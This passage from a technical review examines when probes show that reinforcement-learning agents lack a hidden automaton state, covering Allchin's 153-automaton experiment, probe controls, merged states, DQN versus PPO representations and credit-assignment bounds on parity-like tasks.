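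To remove this effect, Allchin froze the trained agents and probed them on episodes in which every symbol was random. Recovery on this counter fell by nearly half, from 0.48 to 0.26. The probe gap on the agent's own play averaged 0.24 over five runs. Together with the recovery of 0.48, this suggests that one remainder accounted for about half of all steps, compared with a fifth if the agent had visited every remainder equally often.

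In the experiment with 153 random automata, the agents reached at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was uneven visiting rather than unvisited states. Ten automata passed the recovery threshold only on the agents' own play, and four passed it only on random play.

Random play can also mislead. A network might track the state accurately through the histories its own policy produces but lose track in histories that were rare in training. A low score on random play would then be weak evidence of how the agent works in normal use. This matters less for Allchin's agents, because about half of the symbols in their training were picked at random. But in a richer environment, random actions may never get past the first screen, so a tester should report results on both random play and the agent's own play.

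### One layer, one moment, one definition

Researchers have often found that a variable is much easier to read from some layers of a network than from others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies of sentiment in language models in which probes do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The survey argues that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location, the definition of the variable and the test data.

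Whether a probe finds a variable can depend as much on how the variable is defined as on which layer is probed. The survey describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but they reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as the parity of two symbols, so a linear probe could fail on colour even if it could read both of the other variables.

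An agent with memory may encode a variable at some steps and not others, and a probe's average accuracy doesn't show which. Suppose a network tracks parity perfectly for 16 symbols and then loses it. On a 64-symbol episode, a probe that is perfect for 16 steps and at chance for the other 48 has an accuracy of 62.5%, or a recovery of 0.25. A network that tracks parity weakly throughout could produce the same average. Plotting accuracy against step number would distinguish the two cases.

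The control is to probe every layer separately at each stage of the episode. But if a tester tries 30 layers and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. In the experiments with language models, Allchin therefore uses one set of episodes to fit the probes, a second to choose the layer and a third to measure the final accuracy.

### Whether linear read-outs deserve special status

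Most of these results use linear probes, and researchers disagree about whether linear probes are more than a convenient choice. The practical argument for them is that each layer of a network usually starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so if a linear probe can extract a variable, the next layer can do so in one step.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this into a theoretical argument about transformers. A transformer moves information between positions, and from its last layer to its output, through linear maps. Suppose such a map $W$ lets a reader extract a feature $f$ from the activations $h(c)$ in every context $c$:

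$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c))$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed set of weights and $g$ assigns a number to each value of the feature. If we set $w = W^\top \phi$, the left side becomes $w^\top h(c)$. Two contexts with the same value of $f$ must give the same weighted sum, so their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to $w$. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the relevant part of the activations lies in the same subspace in every context, and that linear probes work because the architecture requires it.

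The first step is weak because the theorem covers only "communicable" features, which are by definition features that a linear map can extract. The theorem therefore describes the geometry of linearly readable features but does not prove that a network must make its features linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues also say that the result may not cover features that act through non-linear gating, such as in the part of a transformer that determines which earlier positions it attends to. The theorem also assumes a transformer, whereas Allchin's main agents use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates its memory by multiplying numbers together and does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

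In their own experiment, they trained a small transformer with a non-linear output network to divide numbers modulo 97. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In other runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. These results support the idea that a linear output encourages linear structure. They also show that a network can solve its task using activations that a linear probe reads badly.

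Recurrent networks provide another counterexample. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored the symbols in onion-like layers, with a different magnitude for each position, so any single direction cuts across several layers. Networks with 128 units or more also developed linear codes. Allchin's agents have 128 units, which is weak evidence that they have linear codes too, but they learned a different task from a much weaker training signal.

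A linear probe can read some features that don't have a single direction. According to Lee and colleagues, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which refutes the strong claim that every feature has a single direction. But a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a linear probe with one weighted sum per day can still identify the day. The same kind of probe would work on an agent that stored remainders after division by 7 as angles. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained language model that used a non-linear code for a variable that drives its behaviour, but this is weak evidence that such codes don't exist, because most researchers had looked with linear tools.

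A network can also store a variable linearly without a linear probe being able to read it well. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear storage from linear access, and shows a measurable gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can recover when many features share the same activations.

Allowing any non-linear read-out would be worse than allowing only linear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any algorithm to any network, and it reports nearly perfect matches in experiments on networks with random weights. The read-out therefore needs some limit, and linearity is a reasonable one that is easy to state and hard to abuse. But the tester chooses this limit, and a network may encode a variable non-linearly.

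It is sensible to report both a linear probe and a modest non-linear one. Allchin claims only that a state is linearly recoverable from the policy's features, and repeats the test with a one-hidden-layer probe. The linear probe fell below the recovery threshold on 106 automata, and the non-linear probe also fell below it on 103 of them. The choice of probe made little difference on those tasks, although a network could still use a code that neither probe can decode.

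## When a failed probe shows that a representation is absent

When a probe barely beats guessing, it is tempting to conclude that the network does not represent the variable. But low accuracy can also mean that the probe is not expressive enough, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, and there are other possible explanations. The inference from a failed probe to an absent representation needs four premises:

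- The architecture could have represented the variable.
- The probe could read the variable in the form the network would store it.
- The probe's data cover the states, with enough examples of each.
- The tester probed for the right variable.

A representation can be absent whether or not the architecture could hold it, but the architecture's capacity helps explain why it is absent. Some of Allchin's agents use a network that sees only the last eight symbols. It cannot keep the parity of a 100-symbol sequence however well the training goes, so the developer needs a different network. If the architecture could hold the parity but the trained agent lacks it, the developer should look at the training.

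### The capacity bound

Allchin measures what an architecture can do by training it directly on the answer. This gives the capacity bound:

1. Generate sequences of random symbols and run the automaton on them to get the true state at every step.
2. Train a fresh network of the same design to predict that state.
3. Measure its accuracy on new sequences, including longer ones than it saw in training.

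This training uses no reward, so poor exploration and delayed feedback cannot affect the result. On the counting tasks, the recurrent network that most of the agents use reached 1.00 accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The network with the eight-symbol window did no better than chance on long sequences.

The word "bound" is a little misleading. A high score proves that some setting of the weights represents the state, but a low score proves only that one training run did not find such a setting. More data or a longer run might find one. Allchin acknowledges this for language models, where supervised training often recovers only part of the state, and calls the result "achieved recovery", a lower bound on what the architecture could hold.

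A failed probe counts as a perception gap only when the capacity bound is high. In Allchin's largest experiment, this means the supervised network predicts the state almost perfectly while the reward-trained agents' average recovery stays below 0.5.

### The barcode checksum

The barcode task shows how easily a tester can get the capacity bound wrong. Allchin calls it mined_ean because an algorithm reconstructed the automaton from labelled examples of the checksum rule. The EAN rule multiplies alternate digits by 1 and 3, and a code is valid if the total is divisible by 10. An agent therefore needs 20 states to track both the last digit of the running total (ten possible values) and whether the next digit is multiplied by 1 or 3.

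With 10,000 supervised samples, the network appeared unable to represent the task's 20 states, but with 104,000 the same architecture reached an accuracy of 1.0 on both familiar and longer sequence lengths. A tester who stopped at 10,000 would have wrongly blamed the architecture. Allchin attributes the need for more data to the ten-symbol alphabet. The network has to learn what each of ten digits does in each of 20 states, for a total of 200 transitions, compared with four for parity.

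The agent trained by reward had a probe gap of 0.03. If the 20 states are about equally common, a perfect probe would have a gap of 0.95, so this probe achieved about 3% of the possible gap. A non-linear probe and probes fitted to random play also did no better than chance.

The reward supports this reading. The agent picks the last digit half the time, and if it knows the state, it can then always complete the code. The other half of the time the digit is random, and the code is valid one time in ten. The best possible success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Random play succeeds one time in ten, which gives a normalised reward of 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.18. The trained agent scored the same, so there is no sign that it found a shortcut. Neither the reward nor the probes show that it learned anything useful about the task.

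### Could the probe have read it?

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether probes could read the board from a transformer trained on Othello games. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one hidden layer made significantly fewer errors. Anyone who had stopped at the linear result would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board.

The paper also tested the non-linear probe on a network with random weights, where it barely improved on the linear probe and still got about a quarter of its answers wrong at every layer. If the probe's extra layer had been working out the board itself, it should have helped there too. Lee and colleagues describe a similar result for grammar, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

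If a tester keeps making the probe more powerful, the probe can end up doing the computation itself, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also warns. An unrestricted probe would therefore rarely fail on a memory that still distinguishes the symbol sequences, even if the agent had never learned to count. To make failure informative, the tester has to restrict the probe, and the result then covers only the forms that the restricted probe can read.

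*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* sensibly proposes that a family of probes should work equally well on two networks that carry out the same computation but have their activations stretched, shifted or mixed together differently. Linear probes meet this requirement because adjusting their weights can undo any such difference that loses no information. The coordinates a network happens to use therefore can't by themselves explain why a linear probe fails.

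Probes can also fail because their training went wrong. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a probe may get stuck in a poor solution or give the same answer for every input, so its measured accuracy can be lower than the best it could achieve. In one of Allchin's language-model runs, a linear probe at the end of the log of symbols identified the remainder after division by 7 with 80% accuracy, while a probe with a hidden layer reached only 21%, close to guessing. The larger probe can approximate anything the linear one computes, so the information was available and the larger probe failed to learn to read it.

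The amount of training data also matters. A linear probe for the barcode task has 20 × 129 = 2,580 adjustable numbers, and the preprint's usual procedure would fit them using roughly 4,700 to 11,800 steps, many of them from the same episodes. That is fairly little data, and it could make a probe underestimate a weak representation, although it is hard to see how it could hide a clear one almost completely. A tester can check by doubling the data and seeing whether accuracy rises.

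It also helps to run the same probe on an agent that should have the state, such as Allchin's agents with direct supervision on the true state. On the counter for remainders of 5, their probe gap was about 0.47, compared with 0.24 for agents trained on reward alone. The probe can therefore find this state in this architecture when training has put it there. Without such a comparison, a low score could be due to a simple error, such as mislabelled steps.

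Finally, the probe may be reading from the wrong place. In another of the language-model runs, a linear probe had 70% accuracy at the position where the model picks its action but only 38% at the end of the log just before it. This matters less for Allchin's small agents, because the probe reads the features that feed directly into the output layer. If that layer computes weighted sums, as output layers usually do, any distinction that changes the agent's choice at a given step must affect a weighted sum of those features at that step. But an agent could still compute the state only at the steps where it needs it, and a probe averaged over all steps would then miss it.

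### The test on 153 new automata

One barcode agent can't show how often perception gaps occur or how reliable the label is. Allchin's experiment with 153 random automata is more informative, although the sample excludes tasks that random play does well on and deliberately over-represents ones that looked hard. Each automaton has three to seven states and two or three symbols. The experiment began with 33 automata and added 120 more from a separate random seed.

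Five agents per automaton learned with PPO, a stronger reinforcement-learning algorithm than A2C. The capacity bound was close to perfect, so it could not explain a low probe reading. In all, there were 106 perception gaps, 21 planning gaps and 26 solved automata, meaning the state was readable and the reward was good.

The total is fairly stable under changes to the analysis.

| Probe | Data | Recovery threshold | Perception gaps | Shared with the main 106 |
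|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Agents' own play | 0.5 | 106 | 106 |
| Linear | Agents' own play | 0.3 | 86 | 86 |
| Linear | Agents' own play | 0.4 | 99 | 99 |
| Linear | Agents' own play | 0.6 | 112 | 106 |
| Linear | Agents' own play | 0.7 | 116 | 106 |
| One hidden layer | Agents' own play | 0.5 | at least 103 | 103 |
| Linear | Random play | 0.5 | 112 | 102 |
| One hidden layer | Random play | 0.5 | 109 | 100 |

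The threshold matters more than the probe. At a threshold of 0.3, 86 automata still count as gaps, and these are the clearest cases. Another 30 fall between 0.3 and 0.7, where the network holds part of the state and the label depends on the threshold. Random play, which removes the effect of agents visiting some states much more often than others, slightly increases the total number of gaps.

The number of training runs made little difference. An earlier version of the preprint used three runs instead of five for 120 of the automata and counted 109 gaps. Allchin also repeated the experiment on the original 33 automata with an LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, and found 22 of the same 24 gaps. But all of these checks use the same code and type of task.

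Each label also describes an automaton, based on results averaged over five agents. An average recovery of 0.4 could come from five agents that each hold part of the state, or from two that hold all of it and three that hold none. A developer shipping one agent therefore needs that agent's own probe result.

The split between planning gaps and solved automata is much less stable, because it depends on the reward threshold. At 80% of the optimum there are 15 planning gaps and 32 solved automata, and at 90% there are 31 and 16. If random play counts as zero on the reward scale, the split at 85% becomes 34 and 13. The number of perception gaps stays at 106 throughout, because their definition doesn't involve reward.

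Reward can still help interpret these failed probes. If agents in the perception-gap group held the state in a form that neither probe could read, and their policies used it well, they would earn good reward. However, 104 of the 106 automata had poor reward. A hidden code is possible in those 104, but it would require both that the probes missed it and that the policies used it poorly. An unreadable code, or a different variable altogether, is a serious possibility only in the two automata with good reward.

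### Was it the right variable?

A probe tests only for the variable the researcher chose. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, treats this as inherent in the method and concludes that probes are mainly useful when the researcher already has an idea of which properties matter. The Othello transformer, for example, had represented the board all along, but it distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, while the first researchers had probed for black and white.

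For hidden automata, the main worry is that the agent needs, or has learned, something coarser than the full state. There is good independent evidence that networks learn such coarser representations. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to decide whether a string belonged to a given language. They used about 500 randomly generated languages, each defined by an automaton with up to 14 states. They then tried to read the automaton's state from each network's memory.

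The decoders were not very accurate, they got worse as the automata grew, and non-linear ones did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues found that the networks had grouped the states, although the reasoning so far might suggest that the states were partly absent. Their algorithm tries every way of merging two states, keeps the merger that makes the decoder most accurate, and repeats. Any merger raises accuracy because it leaves fewer states to confuse, so they compared the chosen mergers with random ones. The chosen mergers did better, and the decoder usually became accurate after only a few.

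In a language of simple email addresses, two states that each accept a run of the letters a to d at different places in the address were hard to tell apart in the network's memory. The network had apparently learned the pattern once and used it in both places. In a language of dates, the states that merged tended to be at the same position in the string.

Michalenko and colleagues used the smallest automaton for each language, in which any two states differ on at least one possible continuation of the string. A network that truly cannot distinguish two merged states will therefore get some strings wrong. Their networks learned from only 1,000 examples each, which may have included few of the strings where the difference mattered. They also learned from a correct answer for each complete string, while Allchin's agents had to discover which choices led to reward. So this study makes coarse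 states a realistic possibility for reward-trained agents, but doesn't show how common they are.

We can work out how much merging would mislead Allchin's probe. Suppose that an automaton has $n$ equally common states and the network perfectly distinguishes $k$ groups of them but nothing within a group. The best a probe can do is name one state per group, so it is right on $k/n$ of the steps, and guessing is right on $1/n$. Recovery is then

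$$\frac{k/n - 1/n}{1 - 1/n} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

With six states and one merged pair, recovery is 4/5, well above the threshold, so mild merging of the kind that Michalenko and colleagues usually found would not produce a perception gap. With seven states in three groups, recovery is only 1/3, and the agent would appear to lack the state even if it only needed to tell the three groups apart.

The barcode task is a borderline case of this kind. To complete a code, an agent only needs to know which of ten digits would make it valid. Every choice before the last symbol is equally good, because the agent can complete the code from any state if it gets the final turn. An agent that knew only the completing digit would have a recovery of 9/19, or 0.47, which is just under the threshold. It would be classified as having a perception gap even though it always knew the right move. This can't explain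 the real agent's result, because its probe gap would then be about 0.45 instead of 0.03.

Allchin checked the 153 automata for this problem. Of these, 26 have states that no sequence of symbols can reach, which is harmless because those states never enter the probe's data. Ten have duplicates, meaning reachable states from which exactly the same continuations lead to success. This is a concern because a probe that requires the network to separate duplicates tests for a distinction that the task never uses.

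The check also covers distinctions that matter to the automaton but not to an optimal player. For each state and number of symbols remaining, Allchin computed the best achievable success rate and the symbols that achieve it. States that match on both for every number of symbols remaining form one group, and the probe has to identify only the group. This grouping covers all the duplicates and gives a coarser target on 28 automata. None of the 153 automata changed category, so 106 remained perception gaps.

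This is a useful result, but it tests the objection on only 28 automata, because the grouping leaves the target unchanged on the other 125.

The grouping rule is cautious, so Allchin doesn't claim that the groups are the least an agent must represent. The rule keeps two states apart if they differ at any number of remaining symbols, even a number that never occurs. For example, an automaton may never return to its starting state after the first symbol. An agent in training is then in that state only when at least four symbols remain, so what would be best there with one symbol left is irrelevant. A less cautious rule might merge more states, and some of the 106 agents might hold that coarser variable.

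The groups can also be too coarse to use as a memory. Suppose one barcode's total ends in 1 and its next digit counts once, while another's total ends in 3 and its next digit counts three times. A 9 completes either one, so they belong in the same group. But if the next digit is a 0, the first code then needs a 3 and the second needs a 7. An agent that had merged the two would no longer know which digit to play. It has to remember the position as well as the group, even though the position makes no difference to its immediate choice. An agent can therefore need more distinctions to keep track of the code than to choose the next digit, and a tester who probes only for those needed to choose may miss a failure to keep track.

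Grouping by optimal play also doesn't show which variable a poor agent has learned. An agent with a bad policy may track something simple and coherent, such as whether the last two symbols matched, that suits its own policy but has little to do with the optimal one. The mergers used by Michalenko and colleagues are better suited to finding such a variable because they are based on what the activations separate.

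### What "absent" can mean

*Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that when every attempted probe fails, we have strong but defeasible evidence that the network does not carry information about the variable or a close correlate of it. This is about right for agents too, provided the attempts included more than one kind of probe and the probes had enough data. "Absent" then means that none of the tested probes found the variable in the stated activations, and that controls have made it unlikely that the failures were due to a lack of capacity, a faulty probe, poor data or a badly chosen target.

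The barcode agent comfortably meets this standard because its architecture can represent the state, several probes found almost nothing, and it plays no better than chance. The case for absence is much weaker for the agents that earned at least 85% of the best reward on two random automata without a readable state. Those agents must be choosing their actions on some basis that works, and a tester should look for the variable they use before concluding that they have only a lucky shortcut.

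## Why reward training leaves some variables out

Reward training failed to make the barcode agent's network represent the running checksum, even though the network could have held it and the agent could have used it to earn more than five times as much reward. Training can also leave out a variable simply because the policy has no use for it.

### Two views of what reward teaches

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two opposing views. The first is that an agent must have a good internal model of its environment to act well, so maximising reward is enough to produce one. The second is that reward preserves only what the policy needs to choose actions, and a faithful model has to come from training the network to predict its observations.

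The theorems by Richens and colleagues and by Cifuentes are the best support for the first view, but they apply to agents that can pursue a wide range of goals. An agent trained on a single reward can manage while representing much less of its environment, just as a commuter can memorise the route to one office without knowing the rest of the city. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different kinds of agents.

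What an agent has to remember also depends on what its network has to output. The network can safely merge two histories in memory if it never has to give different outputs after them, either immediately or after any shared continuation.

| What the network has to output | Histories that must stay separate |
|---|---|
| The best action | Those that call for different actions, now or later |
| The value of every action | Those that give some action a different expected reward, now or later |
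| Future observations and rewards | Those that imply different predictions |

Each row preserves at least as many distinctions as the one above. If an agent can predict all its future observations and rewards, it has enough information to work out the value of every action, and the values determine the best action. The reverse doesn't hold, so a network trained only to act can discard the most.

### What recurrent Q-learners remember

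Lambrechts and colleagues studied networks in the middle row. Their agents learn a Q-function, which gives the expected future reward of each action after a given history, and then take the action with the highest value. In one of their environments, the T-Maze, the agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The agent must walk 50 or 100 steps and then turn toward the treasure. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, and bumping into a wall gives a reward of −0.1.

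In the other environment, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a map towards the summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing. The true state stays uncertain here, so the researchers compared the network's memory with the correct belief, which they approximated with a set of sampled positions.

They measured how much information the memory $h$ carries about the belief $b$ by training another network, $T$, to score pairs of the two. The score should be high when $h$ and $b$ come from the same moment and low when they come from different moments. The scores give a lower limit on the mutual information:

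$$I(h;b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(h,b)}\right]$$

Training $T$ pushes the right side up towards the true value. In the 50-step T-Maze, a perfect memory of the state would carry $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits, because there are 102 equally common states. The estimate for the best agents reached about 6.5 bits, so the lower bound was fairly tight.

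Reward rose with this information in every environment. The table pools five kinds of recurrent network, with four training runs of each.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

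These correlations would be positive even if the memory had nothing to do with the reward, since memory and reward both improve over training. Stronger evidence is that the kinds of network with more information in memory also tended to earn more reward at the same point in training, and that no network with less than 5 bits reached the best return in the 50-step maze.

That 5-bit minimum is surprisingly high. To act well, the agent needs one bit for the direction of the treasure and must know whether it has reached the crossroads. Most of the 6.67 bits describe its position along the corridor, which makes no difference to the best action until the end. But position does affect an action's value because the agents discount future reward by 2% per step. A treasure 50 steps away is worth about 1.5 instead of 4. A network that predicts values accurately therefore has to track the distance, which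 probably explains the extra information. Lambrechts and colleagues note more generally that a Q-function usually requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does.

They also tested variables that affect neither by adding one or more numbers that wander at random, along with noisy readings of them, and training a GRU on the enlarged task. During training, the GRU's memory gained information about the original state and lost information about the added numbers. Both changes continued long after the agent had found the optimal policy.

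This supports the second view, but the memory did not discard the added numbers entirely. When there were four, it still carried more information about them than about the maze, because they have much more entropy. The estimate is also a lower bound, so part of the drop could be due to the information being harder for the scoring network to extract.

### Value learners and policy learners

Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar results from agents that learn a policy directly, but there is now some evidence against assuming this. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two agents trained on images of the same maze, in which six left-or-right choices lead to the goal. One used DQN, which learns action values, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to help with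 that. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both agents solved the maze.

The researchers compared the activations for every pair of positions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They were interested in two kinds of pairs. The positions in a symmetric pair pose the same problem once the moves are relabelled, like mirror-image corridors at the same distance from the goal. The positions in a same-action pair have the same best move.

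DQN gave symmetric pairs similar activations but did much less to group positions by their best action. PPO did the opposite. The two groupings overlap too little to explain this away, since only 5% of same-action pairs are also symmetric. (The overlap is larger in the other direction, at 62%, so DQN's activations were bound to show some grouping by action.)

DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data: DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO uses only fresh episodes. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent on a smaller version of the maze, using an algorithm that learns values from fresh episodes. Its activations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective is the main cause of the difference. In the cart-balancing task Cartpole and the video game Pong, the pattern was similar but the symmetry signal was weaker, especially in Pong.

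PPO's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts values. The critic shares most of its layers with the actor, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two can compete for these layers. If the actor's training signal dominates, the layers may serve action choice well and value prediction badly. This is consistent with PPO's result in the maze, where its critic learned a less accurate value function than DQN did.

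These results describe which variables are prominent in a network's representations, and a probe might still decode a variable that has little effect on cosine similarity. The agents also saw the whole maze and didn't need memory. The study is therefore a reason to expect PPO agents to drop more information about hidden task states than Q-learners do, but it doesn't test this.

### An engine whose wear the policy ignored

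*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* tests the two views more directly with TurboSens, a jet engine simulator. The hidden state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear in the sensor readings until the agent's maintenance clears it. Because the simulator exposes the true state, a probe can measure how well a network recovers each part.

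The PPO agent's network tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, but left out the wear. A second network was trained without reward using JEPA, which teaches a network to predict its own encoding of data it has not yet seen. This network recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling. Neither form of training gave a complete model of the engine, which casts doubt on the claim that prediction alone produces a faithful model.

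The paper then combined the two by training a network with JEPA, freezing it, and training a PPO policy on top. The combined agent earned as much of the default reward as ordinary PPO and recovered the wear better than ordinary PPO did. The extra knowledge of wear brought no extra reward, which suggests that PPO had lost little by dropping it. That knowledge would matter much more to a developer who later wanted the same network to predict when an engine will fail.

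TurboSens is a single synthetic environment, and "dropped" means that a probe could not recover the variable well. The simulator's simpler first scenario has a ten-number wear state and no separate fouling layer. According to its dataset card on Hugging Face, the dataset's linear probe can make a network that encodes the state non-linearly appear to fail, and the data do not match any real fleet.

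### When a better algorithm finds the state

The barcode agent and the parity agents that play at random lacked state that their policies needed. Keeping count would win those parity agents 50% more games. Allchin's experiments suggest that the training algorithm is part of the reason the agents lacked this state.

Before trying anything stronger than A2C, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations for its failure on parity. A2C might be too weak, in which case a better algorithm would raise both the probe reading and the reward. Or a single reward at the end of each episode might carry too little information about the state, in which case changing how training divides that reward among the agent's actions should help.

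Allchin compared A2C with PPO, and compared giving every action full credit for the final reward with giving earlier actions less. The experiment covered parity and mod_3, the modulo-3 counter, with five runs of each combination. Unlike A2C, PPO reuses each batch of episodes for several small updates and limits how far each update can move the policy. Allchin's version of PPO also estimated more carefully how much each action had helped.

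The choice of algorithm affected the probe's results substantially, and the method of assigning credit mattered less. Allchin therefore dropped an earlier conclusion that agents cannot learn the hidden state at all from a reward at the end of the episode. On mod_3, where random play scores 0.48, PPO agents averaged 0.94 of the best achievable reward and the probe beat guessing by 36 points.

PPO helped less on parity. Allchin lists parity among the tasks where direct supervision on the true state adds at least 0.20 to the reward, which implies that PPO alone reached no more than about 0.80, compared with 0.67 for random play. A2C still failed on parity with five times as much training, although extra training helped it on mod_3.

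A perception gap therefore depends on the algorithm and the training budget as well as the task. A developer who finds one should try a stronger algorithm before concluding that an agent cannot learn the variable from reward. The experiment doesn't show which part of PPO caused the difference, since several things changed at once.

### Larger counters

Even agents trained with PPO recovered less of the state as the counters grew. The last column of the table divides the probe's improvement over guessing by its improvement over guessing on agents that also had direct supervision on the true state. The middle column adds the gains from supervision that Allchin reported to the reward obtained without supervision.

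| Remainders of | Reward, PPO alone | Reward with supervision | Share of the supervised probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

(Rewards are estimates from a limited number of episodes, so they can come out slightly above 1.)

The drop from 0.99 for remainders of 3 to 0.31 for remainders of 11 is large, but the values in between are too noisy to rank. On the counters for 5 and 7, the reward had standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.27 across runs, so some runs did well and others badly.

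The supervised agents give better evidence about the cause. With the same kind of network and the same reward, they reached at least 0.89 of the optimum on every counter. The policy mostly learned to use the state once training put it into the network, so the missing state was the main obstacle on these tasks.

The figure of 0.83 for remainders of 2 is probably not a partial failure, though it looks like one. The agent wins if the last digit is 0, so a good policy keeps playing 0. About 75% of all digits are then 0, so always guessing 0 is right about that often. A probe can improve on that by at most about 25 points, and Allchin measured 26.

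### Tasks that never forget

Parity and the counter for remainders of 2 each have two states and two symbols. Perfect play wins 75% of episodes on both, and random play scores 0.67. But PPO nearly solved the counter and struggled with parity. The two tasks differ in what each symbol does to the state.

| Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: even | even | odd |
| Parity: odd | odd | even |
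| Remainder of 2: zero | zero | one |
| Remainder of 2: one | zero | one |

In parity, a 0 leaves both states alone and a 1 swaps them. Either symbol takes different states to different states, so every earlier symbol continues to matter. In the remainder counter, a 0 always leads to one state and a 1 to another, whatever the current state is, so the latest symbol alone determines the state.

Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The barcode checksum is also one. So are the counters for odd numbers from 3 to 11, because doubling a remainder and adding a digit can be undone when the divisor is odd. Other automata have at least one symbol that merges states. In Allchin's examples, these mergers happen often enough that a short memory of recent symbols is sufficient.

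The number of states in a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Parity is hard even though it has only two states, fewer than the four in an easy task that forbids three 0s in a row. The length of time the agent must remember something doesn't explain the difficulty by itself either, since PPO solved a workflow in which the agent has to set a bit once and hold it for a long time.

### Why early actions earn so little credit

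Allchin's proposed explanation starts from how reward training assigns credit. After an episode, the algorithm makes the agent's actions more likely in proportion to the reward $R$. For the action $a_t$ taken after history $h_t$, the change in the weights is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right] = \sum_a W(h_t,a)\,\nabla \pi(a \mid h_t)$$

Here $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase the quantity after it, and $W(h_t,a)$ is the chance of winning after action $a$. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. If every action has the same chance of winning, the whole sum is zero and the training signal carries no information about which action to take.

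This happens in parity after one chance symbol. Suppose the agent plays a 0 or a 1 and chance picks the next symbol. The parity is then equally likely to be even or odd, whatever it was before. If the agent's later moves ignore what came before, it wins half the time whichever symbol it played, so its action can affect the reward only if it also picks every later symbol. With $s$ steps still to come and a probability $c$ of controlling each one, the agent picks them all with probability $c^s$.

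Other permutation automata mix more slowly than parity. Allchin measures the speed with $\sigma$, an upper bound on how much of the difference between states' winning chances survives one random symbol. It is 0 for parity, so none of the difference survives, and about 0.81 for mod_5, which tracks remainders after division by 5.

1. Let $d$ be the difference in winning chances between the best and worst action at step $t$, and let $B$ be an upper limit on the average size of $\nabla \log \pi$. The training signal from that action is at most $Bd/2$.
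2. On a permutation automaton, steps that the agent controls cannot increase the differences between states, and each random step shrinks them by at least the factor $\sigma$. After $k$ random steps, $d$ is at most $2\sqrt{|Q|}\,\sigma^k$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states.
3. Each later step contributes a factor of 1 with probability $c$ and $\sigma$ with probability $1-c$, or $c+(1-c)\sigma$ on average.

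Together these give the bound on the average training signal from an action with $s$ steps still to come:

$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\bigl(c+(1-c)\sigma\bigr)^s$$

The derivation assumes that reward comes only at the end, that every action receives full credit for it, that who controls each step is chosen independently at random, and that $\sigma$ is below 1. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent's actions after any given action don't depend on that action or on any symbol that follows it. An untrained agent that plays at random satisfies this last assumption.

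For an action with ten steps left and $c = 0.5$, the decay factor for parity is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. For mod_5, it is $(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.81)^{10}$, or about 0.37. At the start of a 32-symbol episode, with 31 steps left, the mod_5 factor is about 0.04 and the parity factor is less than one in a billion.

By contrast, an agent that completes Allchin's authenticate, fetch and submit routine stays in the accepting state whatever follows. Random symbols never obscure the difference between finishing and failing, so an early action can receive full credit.

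### What the bound leaves open

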